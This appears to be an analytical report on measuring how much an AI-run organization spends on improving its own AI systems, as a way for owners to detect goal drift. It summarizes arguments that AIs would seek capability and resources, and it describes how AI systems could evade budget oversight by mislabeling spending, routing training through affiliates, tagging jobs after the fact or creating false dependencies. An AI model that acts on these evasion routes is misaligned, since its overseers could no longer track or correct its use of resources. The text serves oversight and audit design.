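# The share of compute and capital that an AI-run organization spends on improving its own AI systems

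## AI-run organizations and why their spending on themselves matters

An AI-run organization is one where AI systems make most of the operating and budget decisions, whoever owns it. It could be a company, a charity or a public agency. Its principals are the people or bodies it ought to act for: owners, funders, customers under contract, or a legislature. Its commissioned output is the products and services its principals asked for.

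Such an organization can spend its whole budget on that output, or it can spend some of it on making its own AI systems more capable. Money and computing used to increase capability count as self-improvement spending. The self-improvement share is this spending divided by a stated total, such as the whole budget. Principals have reason to want some of it, since better systems may settle insurance claims faster or more cheaply. They also have reason to monitor it, because AI systems with aims of their own might buy capability to pursue those aims. Principals can do this by reading the budget, even if they cannot check thousands of decisions a day.

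No large organization is fully AI-run yet, but AI can run an organization to different degrees. An AI system may set prices while people approve every purchase, or it may make purchases with a credit card while people keep the power to shut it down.

### A shop run by a language model

In the best-documented small case, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in an office lunchroom in San Francisco and named it Claudius. Anthropic develops the Claude family of language models, and Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses. Willison, in *Project Vend*, reproduced part of Claudius's instructions: it was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. These instructions were the commission, and the two companies were the principals. Claudius found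 suppliers competently enough, but it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded from this first phase that the company would not hire Claudius.

The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). Newer Claude models replaced the original one, and Claudius gained customer records, a web browser and a view of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop opened in New York and London. Anthropic also added a second AI agent (a model that can act through tools as well as write) as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic also made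 Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which seems to have helped more than adding the chief executive. People still approved purchases, stacked the shelves and stopped bad deals, including a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids.

Spending limits show how much authority people have delegated to an AI. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the AI-run shop in late 2025, a person at first approved each order. Later Claudius, the AI running the shop, could spend up to $80 per purchase from a starting budget of $1,000, according to the Journal reporter's account, published in Hebrew by the Israeli newspaper Globes. Journalists persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all the stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost more than $1,000.

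Andon Labs has since delegated more. In 2026 it gave Luna, an agent also built on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired two people, though Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). By September the shop was short of customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarizes an SFGATE article. The agent running a similar café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

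Claudius failed its principals mostly by being too obliging to customers, which Anthropic suspects is a result of training models to be helpful. Its mistake with the eggs was bad judgment, and none of this looks like a system enriching itself. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the newer models and built the tools that improved the shop, so the shop's own accounts would show little of what those improvements cost.

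The large organizations closest to being AI-run are the companies that develop the leading AI models. People run these companies and set their budgets, but each year the companies hand more of their engineering and research to their own models, and they spend heavily on improving those models.

### Compute, training and inference

Most self-improvement spending goes to compute, which means computing work or capacity. People measure compute in operations (single arithmetic steps), chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or dollars.

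A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that changes those numbers. In its basic form, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that starts from a finished model and uses narrower material, such as a firm's past correspondence. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well.

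Inference means running the model with its parameters fixed. Claudius used inference for each reply to a customer and each search for a supplier. The same model, running on the same chips for the same hour, could instead write code for its successor.

An organization that wants more capability can train a new model, fine-tune the one it has, or rent a stronger one from someone else. It can also keep its current model and pay for more chips, so that more copies run at once or each copy works longer on a problem.

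### From a high share to a suspicion of drift

Suppose that the AI systems running an organization have come to pursue aims other than those of its principals. Call that drift. The argument that a budget could reveal it has three premises:

1. Greater capability helps with almost any aim, so an organization pursuing aims of its own would buy it.
2. Buying capability uses compute and money, which leave records.
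3. An organization serving its principals would buy less.

If all three hold, an unusually high self-improvement share is evidence of drift. "Evidence" here means only that a high share is more probable in an organization that has drifted than in one that has not. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{odds of drift given a high share} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{high share} \mid \text{drift})}{P(\text{high share} \mid \text{no drift})}$$

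Invented figures show how much the estimate of drift depends on the fraction. Suppose principals start by giving drift a 10 percent chance, and expect 60 percent of drifted organizations and 20 percent of faithful ones to show a high share. If they see a high share, they should raise their estimate to 25 percent. If they instead expected half of faithful organizations to show a high share, the estimate should rise only to about 12 percent. Premise 1 is the reason to think the top of the fraction is large, premise 3 is the reason to think the bottom is small, and premise 2 is the reason principals have a share to look at.

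If capability helps with almost any aim, it also helps an organization serve its principals, so a faithful organization would buy it for the same reason as a drifted one. Premise 3 therefore needs another reason to expect the faithful organization to stop sooner, such as a delivery deadline or an owner who wants dividends. Premise 2 also has a gap, because an invoice for chip-hours records the amount but may not record the purpose. How serious these problems are depends on bookkeeping and on how businesses behave. Premise 1, by contrast, is a claim about goal-directed systems in general and has its own literature.

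### Why almost any aim would favor capability

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its best-known early form in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He described several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have, including self-improvement. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His reason for including self-improvement was that changes to a system's own software or hardware last, so a system that gets better at reaching its goal, whatever that goal is, benefits over its entire future. The stock example is a chess-playing robot, which in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the view, seeks more computing power for its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors.

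How much an AI-run organization has reason to spend on improving its own systems depends largely on how long it expects to operate. Suppose an upgrade takes ten days' output and raises output by 1 percent from then on. The organization needs a thousand days to recover the lost output. It therefore has reason to make the upgrade if it has no end date, but not if it has a six-month contract and no work after that.

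In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the general idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed cognitive enhancement among these goals, along with self-preservation, better technology, acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are.

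Bostrom then qualified the point heavily. Intelligence takes time, effort, storage and processing, and an agent may prefer to have less of it to save those resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its brain. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, an organization that can rent a stronger model by the hour has less reason to train one, even if its aims are entirely its own.

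Bostrom described a case in which an AI would have a very strong incentive to improve itself. The AI must have fairly unbounded goals and be in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to gain a decisive advantage. Popular versions of the argument tend to drop these conditions. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, holds that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever one wants. Bostrom's version is more believable for a system with modest aims and a finite budget, because it predicts that the system would value capability but leaves open how much it would spend on it.

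### Salib's objection: the successor may not share your aims

Omohundro saw a danger in his own argument, since a mistaken change could also last forever. In *AGI-08 Talk*, his conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) warned that a modification that subtly altered a system's goals would spoil everything the system did afterwards, judged by its current goals. He concluded that systems would study themselves closely before making changes, but would still make them.

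The law professor Peter Salib, by contrast, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry about highly capable AI because alignment, the task of making a system's aims match those of its maker, is hard. An AI building its own successor faces the same problem.

Salib gave two reasons why an AI could not align a new system with itself by copying over its own objective. The first is that an objective may refer to the system that holds it. If a paper-clip machine earns credit only for clips that it makes, a stronger machine with the same objective would compete with it for steel. The second reason applies even if both systems share one objective. Training does not reliably instill the objective that the trainer wrote down, and may instill something that merely coincided with reward. In an experiment Salib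 cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. A machine that learned in this way to value bending wire could train a successor that values casting metal. The successor would be disastrous for the first machine's learned goal, even though it did better on the written one.

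The AI also could not copy its actual goals into a successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. Editing itself instead would not help. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib pointed out that the altered system would want to keep its new goals, so it would not change itself back.

According to Salib, whether an AI would act on this reasoning depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved system. He thought this was the most likely of the six possible orders because each ability seems to require most of the one before it. Most people can grasp the risk, a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicted that AI would plateau at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. Part of his evidence, now out of date, was that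 GPT-4, a model from 2023, could explain the risk but was not very good at machine-learning research.

The objection is a good one, but "would not want to" is too strong, because a system might accept some risk for a large enough gain. Suppose carrying on unchanged is worth 1, a successor that keeps the same aims is worth 1 + *g*, and a successor that does not is worth zero. Building the successor is then worthwhile on average if the chance that it has different aims is below *g*/(1 + *g*). A 10 percent gain justifies a risk of up to about 9 percent, a doubling justifies up to 50 percent, and a tenfold gain justifies up to 90 percent. Salib's argument for restraint is therefore most convincing for ordinary improvements and least convincing in Bostrom's special case, where the gain is enormous.

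Salib's argument also covers some purchases better than others. He conceded that running the same model on faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement. But he argued that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get that hardware, which people could notice, and that great speed might itself change the system's priorities. An organization with a budget, however, can order chips. He also doubted that running many copies would be safe, since copies with self-regarding goals might compete and large groups often stray from what their members want. Those doubts are weaker for an organization that already coordinates many copies of one model. So if an organization has drifted and cannot align a successor, we should expect it to spend heavily on chips and little on training new models.

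It is less clear how the objection affects the three-premise argument. Salib's caution also applies to faithful organizations, because a successor that nobody can align may not serve the principals either. If drifted and faithful organizations both hold back, both of their shares fall, and the difference between them may hardly change. A low share would then offer little reassurance that an organization is faithful. Salib's paper doesn't discuss budgets, but it implies that a system that has paused until it can align its successors has good reason to pay for alignment research. In the accounts, that work would look much like the safety research its principals hope to see.

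## What the self-improvement share is a share of

Before principals can call a self-improvement share high, they have to decide what it is a share of. Both parts of the fraction must cover the same period:

$$\text{self-improvement share} = \frac{\text{self-improvement spending in a period}}{\text{a stated total for the same period}}$$

Principals must choose what to count as self-improvement, which total to divide it by, and what unit to use for both. These choices alone can change the share from 20 percent to 100 percent for the same organization in the same quarter.

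Suppose AI systems run a parcel-delivery company. They plan routes, dispatch vans, deal with customers and decide how to spend the company's $100 million a quarter. The owners are the principals, and delivered parcels are the commissioned output.

| Spending in the quarter | $ million | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | 40 | | |
| Vehicles and staff | 30 | | |
| Fine-tuning on route data | 8 | | 8 |
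| General training run | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Experiments | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Internal agents working on its models | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluation and safety | 2 | | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 |

External inference means running models to produce commissioned output, which here covers planning routes and answering customers. The internal agents do work such as writing code for the company's next model. For simplicity, we assume that every line except vehicles and staff is pure compute.

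### What to count on top

The narrow count covers the general training run, the experiments and the internal agents, which total $20 million. This spending makes the company's models better at most tasks, including those unrelated to parcels. The broad count adds fine-tuning and evaluation, for a total of $30 million. One reason to include them is that fine-tuning makes a model more capable and developers use evaluation results to decide what to train next. But fine-tuning a model on one city's streets improves little except its ability to deliver parcels there, which is what the owners are paying for.

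An even narrower count would include only the final training run, which produces the released model, but that would miss most of the spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it went to final runs. Compute for final runs can also fall while total spending on research compute rises. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

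*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report compute separately for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Principals could use those figures to calculate either count themselves, but the company would first have to log its compute by use.

### What to divide by

| | Whole budget ($100m) | All compute ($70m) | Left after delivery costs ($30m) |
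|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count ($20m) | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| Broad count ($30m) | 30% | 43% | 100% |

(Delivery costs are external inference plus vehicles and staff. They also come to $70 million, by coincidence.)

The share of the whole budget is the easiest for owners to understand, since it is how many cents of each dollar went to better models. But it depends heavily on the kind of business. A software company with the same AI spending and no vans would have a share of 29 percent instead of 20. Dividing by compute instead removes that difference.

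Both of these shares also fall when orders grow and spending on the models does not. Suppose orders double, so that inference costs $80 million and vehicles and staff cost $60 million. The narrow share drops to 12 percent of the budget and 18 percent of compute, but it remains 67 percent of the budget left after delivery costs.

That remainder is probably the best of the three totals for detecting drift, because it is the money the AI systems were most free to spend. It has to include any profit the company keeps or pays out. The broad share is 100 percent here because the company spent all of the remainder on its AI and paid its owners nothing. If it had paid them the $10 million it spent on the general training run, the broad share would have been 67 percent.

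The remainder's weakness is that it depends on what counts as a delivery cost. If the company's accountants move fine-tuning on route data into delivery costs, the remainder shrinks to $22 million and the narrow share rises from 67 to 91 percent, without any change in spending.

In real accounts, too, the share depends on which total it is measured against. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is 66 percent of its compute bill but about 35 percent of its operating costs.

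The choice of total can change which company has the higher share. Epoch AI compared 2025 spending at Anthropic with spending at MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer. It estimated that research compute was 45 percent of all expenses at MiniMax and 42 percent at Anthropic. With inference costs excluded from the total, the shares were 51 percent at MiniMax and 59 percent at Anthropic. Epoch based its Anthropic figures on press reports, and they turned out to be too low. It put the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The comparison is therefore poor evidence about which company had the higher share, though it is still good evidence that the choice of total matters.

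Chan and colleagues suggest tracking compute as a percentage of all research and development spending, because that percentage should rise as machines take over work from researchers. It looks similar to the self-improvement share but measures something else, since it could be 95 percent even in an organization that hardly does any research.

### Operations, chip-hours or dollars

Any share of the whole budget has to be measured in dollars, because no other unit can cover vans and wages as well as chips. But the price of compute varies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts.

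Suppose the delivery company rents the chips for its $20 million of model work at short notice, when the same hours would have cost $10 million on long contracts. The narrow share is then 29 percent of compute in dollars but only 17 percent in chip-hours (10 out of 60). If the company later moves that work to long contracts, its dollar share will fall even though it does the same amount of training.

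Counting operations gives a third answer, since newer chips perform more operations per hour and any chip spends part of its time waiting for data. Dollars are the right unit for measuring what the principals gave up. Chip-hours or operations are better for tracking the amount of model work over time, because price changes don't affect them.

### Three tests for what belongs in the numerator

A list of categories won't cover every kind of spending, so principals also need a rule for classifying the rest. The rule could depend on the organization's stated purpose for the spending, on who benefits from it, or on whether commissioned output would suffer if it stopped.

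Spending is easiest to classify by its stated purpose. Whoever approves a payment writes down what it is for, and the principals sort payments by those descriptions. In an AI-run organization, however, the AI systems being checked write the descriptions, and they could understate the share without lying. A more capable model really will deliver parcels better, so "to improve deliveries" is a true description of the general training run, the experiments and the agents. If all three were described that way, the narrow share would be zero.

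Classifying spending by who benefits depends less on how the spending is labeled. Fine-tuning on route data helps customers, and agents that write training code help improve the company's next model. The $10 million general training run does both, because the same model will plan routes and work on its successor, so its cost is hard to split. Owners eventually benefit from anything that raises profit, so almost all self-improvement could pass as work for the principals. Since most of the benefit lies in the future, the principals would be relying on a forecast, probably one made by the AI systems.

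Under the stopping test, spending counts as self-improvement if ending it at the start of the quarter would not have reduced or delayed that quarter's deliveries. Deliveries would fail at once without external inference or vans, but the quarter's parcels would arrive as usual without the general training run, the experiments or the internal agents. Whether fine-tuning counts depends on how fast the roads and the customers change. In this example, the test gives the narrow count plus some part of the other $10 million. Its main advantage is that principals can check the answer by ordering a pause.

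In some organizations, stopping self-improvement work would even raise output. Anthropic's prospectus says customer demand exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware, so the company could move chips from training to serving customers who are now waiting.

However, the stopping test only makes sense for spending on AI. Applied more widely, it would count ordinary upkeep as self-improvement, since a van that misses its service will usually run until the end of the quarter. The result also depends on the length of the period. Over five years, a delivery company that never improved its models might lose its customers to one that did. AI systems could also rig the test by making route planning depend on the research agents, so that a pause would delay parcels and the agents would appear essential.

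Still, it is the best of the three for an initial sort, provided the principals set the period in advance and look for dependencies that nobody needed. Stated purposes are worth recording anyway, because principals can later compare them with what the spending produced.

### Safety research and efficiency work

The tests give different results for safety research. If the delivery company stopped this research, parcels would keep arriving, so it counts as self-improvement under the stopping test. Its stated purpose is to make the systems safer. Who benefits depends on the kind of research. Research that makes models easier to oversee helps the owners, but research on making successors keep the current models' aims helps the owners only if they share those aims.

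Chan and colleagues include safety and security research in AI research and development, which suits their question of how much of the whole research process AI has taken over. For principals watching for drift, either including or excluding safety work creates a bad incentive. Including it makes a careful organization look worse than a careless one, while excluding it lets an organization hide other spending by labeling it as safety work. The delivery company, for example, would cut its narrow share from 20 to 16 percent by reclassifying its $4 million of internal agents as safety researchers.

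Safety work is best reported on a separate line, excluded from the narrow count of self-improvement spending but included in the broad one. Principals can also commission safety work themselves, as a named project whose results come to them, and it then counts as part of the commissioned output.

Efficiency work, which reduces the compute needed to run a model, counts as self-improvement even if the model can do nothing new. It belongs in the numerator, preferably with its own tag. A method that halves the compute needed to plan a route may also halve the compute needed to run a research agent. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance as a direct measure of AI progress.

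Successful efficiency work can also raise the share without any increase in spending on model work. Suppose some of the delivery company's experiments cut external inference from $40 million to $30 million while it delivers the same number of parcels. If the company returns the savings to its owners, they are better off and its budget falls to $90 million. Its narrow share then rises from 20 to 22 percent of the budget and from 29 to 33 percent of compute, although the model work has not grown. If the company spends the savings on training instead, the narrow share reaches 30 percent of the budget and 43 percent of compute. The owners would learn more from how the company used the $10 million than from the share.

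### Capability from vendors and affiliates

The delivery company could also rent a better model from a vendor. Suppose the new model costs $44 million a quarter for work that cost $40 million with the old one. The company could reasonably count the extra $4 million, plus the cost of switching, as purchased capability. Counting all $44 million as self-improvement would include money it has to spend on some model just to deliver parcels. If it counted none, its accounts would hide a real gain in capability, as those of Claudius's shop did.

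This makes companies that train models only somewhat easier to compare with companies that rent them. If the delivery company dropped its own $20 million of model work when it switched, its budget would be $84 million and its narrow share, including the premium, would be about 5 percent. Its systems might still improve faster than before, because the vendor spreads the cost of training over many customers. Once the vendor withdraws the old model, there is no old price to compare, and the company can only guess at the premium.

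An organization can hide the spending more easily by using an affiliate, meaning a company that it controls or that is under common control with it. Suppose the delivery company cancels its general training run and pays an affiliate $10 million for "technical services". The affiliate trains the model and hands it over. The narrow share falls from 20 to 10 percent, even though nothing else has changed.

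Principals can prevent this by counting training that an affiliate does with the organization's money, as well as training the affiliate pays for itself if the organization will be able to use the model. They then need to cancel out payments between the two companies to avoid counting the same dollar twice. They should also be careful about which affiliates they add, because including a large cloud or advertising business in the total can hide a great deal of training. Epoch AI's first guess is that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta each use roughly half of their parent's compute. At that ratio, a laboratory that devoted 80 percent of its compute to self-improvement would show a share of about 40 percent when measured against the whole group.

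Self-improvement spending is harder to assign when one company owns part of another. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic and sell it compute, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. When Anthropic pays Google for chips to train Claude, the payment is self-improvement spending for Anthropic and sales revenue for Google, even though Google owns part of Anthropic. A stake alone is a weak reason to count the training as Google's, though control of Anthropic or a right to use the model would be a stronger one.

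### Chips and commitments that run for years

Chips can be used for anything, so buying them doesn't necessarily count as self-improvement spending. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Principals should split the cost of chips according to how they are used, and list idle chips separately. Idle capacity matters because an organization that distrusts its successor models could still gain a lot by using it to run more copies of its current model.

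The share also depends on when an organization counts the cost of its compute. Epoch AI could treat OpenAI's 2024 cloud bill as covering all of its compute because OpenAI owned very few chips. An organization that buys chips pays for years of compute at once. If the delivery company spends $48 million on chips that last four years, it should charge $3 million to each quarter. Otherwise its share would jump in the quarter of the purchase and then look too low for almost four years.

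Long contracts create a much bigger gap between spending and commitments. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). By then or soon after, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute. This total equals about 36 years of spending at the 2026 rate. Only $69.8 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after September, and about half by the end of 2030. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a slightly higher total, $900.9 billion, and another $150 billion to $175 billion with no fixed dollar commitment.

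Dividing a sum like that by one year's budget would be meaningless. It would also count the chips as self-improvement spending, although Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and could use them to serve customers.

Some of the commitments are also firmer than others. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can leave a contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Google at least $114.5 billion under another contract whether or not it uses the capacity. About 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

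The yearly share should therefore include only the rented compute that goes to self-improvement, and should count its cost only as the capacity becomes available, which is how Anthropic records it. A separate schedule should list commitments, showing how much is due each year and how much the organization could still cancel.

Principals can use that schedule to see spending commitments that the share leaves out. Suppose the delivery company signs a five-year lease for $10 million of chips a quarter, starting next year. It has committed $200 million, twice its quarterly budget, but this quarter's narrow share is still 20 percent. If the owners later decide that 20 percent is too much, they will still have to pay for the chips, so another training run on them will seem almost free.

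## Separating training, experiments and inference in a compute ledger

The delivery company could calculate its self-improvement share because it knew how it had spent its $70 million compute budget. It could not have learned this from a cloud bill, because the same chips may plan routes in the morning and train a model at night. To divide the bill by use, the company needs a compute ledger, which assigns every chip-hour to a job and every job to a purpose.

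### Building the ledger

Suppose the company rents 16,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Over the roughly 2,190 hours in a quarter, that comes to 35 million chip-hours and $70 million.

A program called a scheduler decides which chips run each job. The company sets it to reject any job that isn't tagged with its owner (the person or AI agent that requested it), its purpose and its model. The model tag lists the model that the job runs and, if there is one, the model that the job is meant to improve. Jobs must be tagged before they start, because an agent that tags its jobs afterwards can pick whichever purpose looks best in the accounts. The scheduler then meters each job by multiplying the number of chips it holds by the hours it holds them.

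The company also pays for chips that sit idle. Suppose jobs use 28 million of the 35 million chip-hours. If the company spreads the cost of the other 7 million across jobs in proportion to use, each used hour costs $2.50 instead of $2. The general training run, the experiments and the internal agents together use 8 million hours, so the narrow count of self-improvement spending is $20 million.

But chips are often idle because someone has reserved them. Suppose the company reserved 6 million of the idle hours for surges in parcel orders and 1 million for the general training run. If it charges idle hours to whoever reserved them, the narrow count falls to $18 million. If it had reserved all 7 million for the training run, the narrow count would be $30 million, or 43 percent of compute.

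Charging reserved hours to whoever reserved them is the better rule, because reserving chips for a training run is a decision to spend money on it. The company can divide unreserved idle hours in proportion to use. Principals should settle the rule before the quarter starts. They can then see from the separate line for idle chips how much difference the rule makes.

Finally, the company checks that used and idle hours add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the quarter, and that their cost matches the cloud bills. Power use can also reveal chips that are missing from the invoices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes about 1,450 watts for an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If the delivery company rents H100s, its 16,000 chips should draw at most about 23 megawatts before cooling. A reading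 of 30 megawatts would suggest that some of the site's chips are missing from the ledger.

Epoch AI has tried this kind of check from outside. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, and 1.64 million based on reported cloud spending. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. For Anthropic, reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year.

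Someone working from public figures could therefore miss a large discrepancy. Principals with the invoices and meter readings should do much better, but even a perfect match would confirm only the total. They would still need to check how the organization divided it.

### The seven categories in Metric 12

The breakdown of compute that Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report is the twelfth of their metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. It has seven categories, measured in operations. Here the delivery company's $70 million is sorted into them, with an invented split of the general training run:

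| Category | What it covers | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data | 6 |
| Mid-training | A shorter stage on more carefully chosen data | 1 |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 11 |
| Evaluation | Tests of models, here including safety work | 2 |
| Experimentation | Trial runs to learn how to build better models | 6 |
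| Internal inference | Coding and research agents working for the company | 4 |
| External deployment | Planning routes and answering customers | 40 |

They rate the feasibility of this metric as moderate to high. AI companies probably track compute closely already, to control costs and plan their infrastructure, and a pre-training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. They think the main difficulty is deciding which category each use of compute belongs to. They suggest that companies build one classifier to tag cluster jobs and another to tag the logs of internal agents. They also warn that companies may define the categories differently, and that the figures would be commercially sensitive.

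That rating is convincing for pre-training but optimistic for post-training and internal inference. The delivery company's $11 million of post-training includes $3 million from the general training run and $8 million for fine-tuning on route data. The narrow count includes the $3 million but not the $8 million, so principals need the purpose tags as well as the category.

### When generating text is part of training

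The chips' activity alone does not establish the purpose of the work, because training can include inference. In reinforcement learning, each time the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the new version has to produce a new set of attempts for scoring. This step is inference because the parameters stay fixed during the attempts.

Generating the model's attempts takes up much of the training time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which it took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of each training step. In the paper's own smaller test, it took 49 percent, or 58 percent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Developers generate the attempts with the same software they use to serve customers.

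*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project that trained two Cantonese language models. The main stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours, and all the other training stages together took 327. Generation accounted for 81 percent of the time per step for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger one. If the developers had recorded generation as inference, their training total would have dropped from 2,024 chip-hours to roughly 600. They also used 775 chip-hours on failed attempts at reinforcement learning, and a ledger should count those hours toward the run they were meant to produce.

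Larger clusters often use separate machines for training and inference. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a small group of "training" nodes (servers containing several chips) adjusted the model's parameters, while a larger group of "inference" nodes generated its attempts at tasks. An inventory of that cluster would list most of it as inference hardware, even though every node was used to train the model.

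The ratio of inference to training compute also depends on whether the ledger counts the hours that chips are held or the hours that they work. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model for which 20 nodes generated attempts and 8 nodes trained on them, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. But the training nodes spent 75 percent of their time waiting for data. The paper therefore reports that inference used about five times as much compute as training, though its own figures seem to imply ten times. For a smaller model, it reports a ratio of about 14 to 1.

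The ledger should charge the whole reinforcement learning loop, including generation, scoring and waiting, to the model whose parameters it changes. Suppose the $3 million of post-training in the delivery company's general training run is all reinforcement learning, and 80 percent of it goes to generation. If the company recorded the generation as external inference, the narrow count would fall from $20 million to $17.6 million.

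Synthetic data creates a similar problem without the loop. A developer runs one model to write examples, stores them, and later trains another model on them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, reports that the developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data. They also ran a model on candidate problems to discard the ones it already solved too often to learn from.

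The company should charge the cost of generating synthetic data to the model the data is meant to train, in the quarter when it generates the data. If it waited until a model used the data, it could spend several quarters building up a large stock while its ledger recorded no self-improvement spending. When a later model reuses the data, only the new training adds to that spending.

### Internal agents and customer logs

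An internal agent may fix the parcel-tracking page and then rewrite the training code. Both tasks use the same model to write code on the same chips, and Metric 12 counts both as internal inference. A rise in internal inference could therefore come from more work on customer software rather than on improving AI systems.

The company should tag each of an agent's tasks by what the finished work goes into. If each program's code has its own repository, the record of changes will usually show this. Writing code for the tracking page counts as a cost of commissioned output, and writing training code counts as self-improvement. For abandoned work, the company has to rely on the task that the agent received. Some code serves both purposes, and the company should list the cost of writing it on a shared line until it has a rule for dividing joint costs.

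Customer logs are harder to classify because a company may later use them for training. Suppose a model answers a customer's question about a late parcel, and six months later the company trains its next model on the conversation. The company would have answered the customer anyway, so the original inference should still count as external inference. Self-improvement should include only the extra compute needed to use the log, such as compute for filtering the conversations, scoring the answers and training on them.

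The same rule covers inference that the company runs partly to collect data. If the model writes four answers when the customer needs one, and the company keeps the other three for training, it should record the compute for those three as self-improvement. A useful test is whether the company would still have run the computation if it had to delete the log the next day. When a log changes purpose, the company should add a dated entry and keep the original tag, so that principals can follow the change.

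All of these rules depend on where the output goes, so the ledger has to track files as well as chips. The rules also depend on the organization keeping the ledger honestly, since it writes the entries itself.

### Checking the tags from outside

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics companies collect are hard to verify, and suggest that independent third parties help corroborate them. Such checks matter even more when the AI systems being checked write the tags that classify their own compute use.

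Principals could start by having an auditor draw chip-hours at random from the ledger. For each one, the auditor inspects the job's code, its input data and the destination of its output. Drawing chip-hours instead of jobs gives a large training run its proper weight among thousands of small tasks. If a fraction $p$ of the chip-hours have the wrong tag, the chance that $n$ draws include at least one of them is

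$$1-(1-p)^n$$

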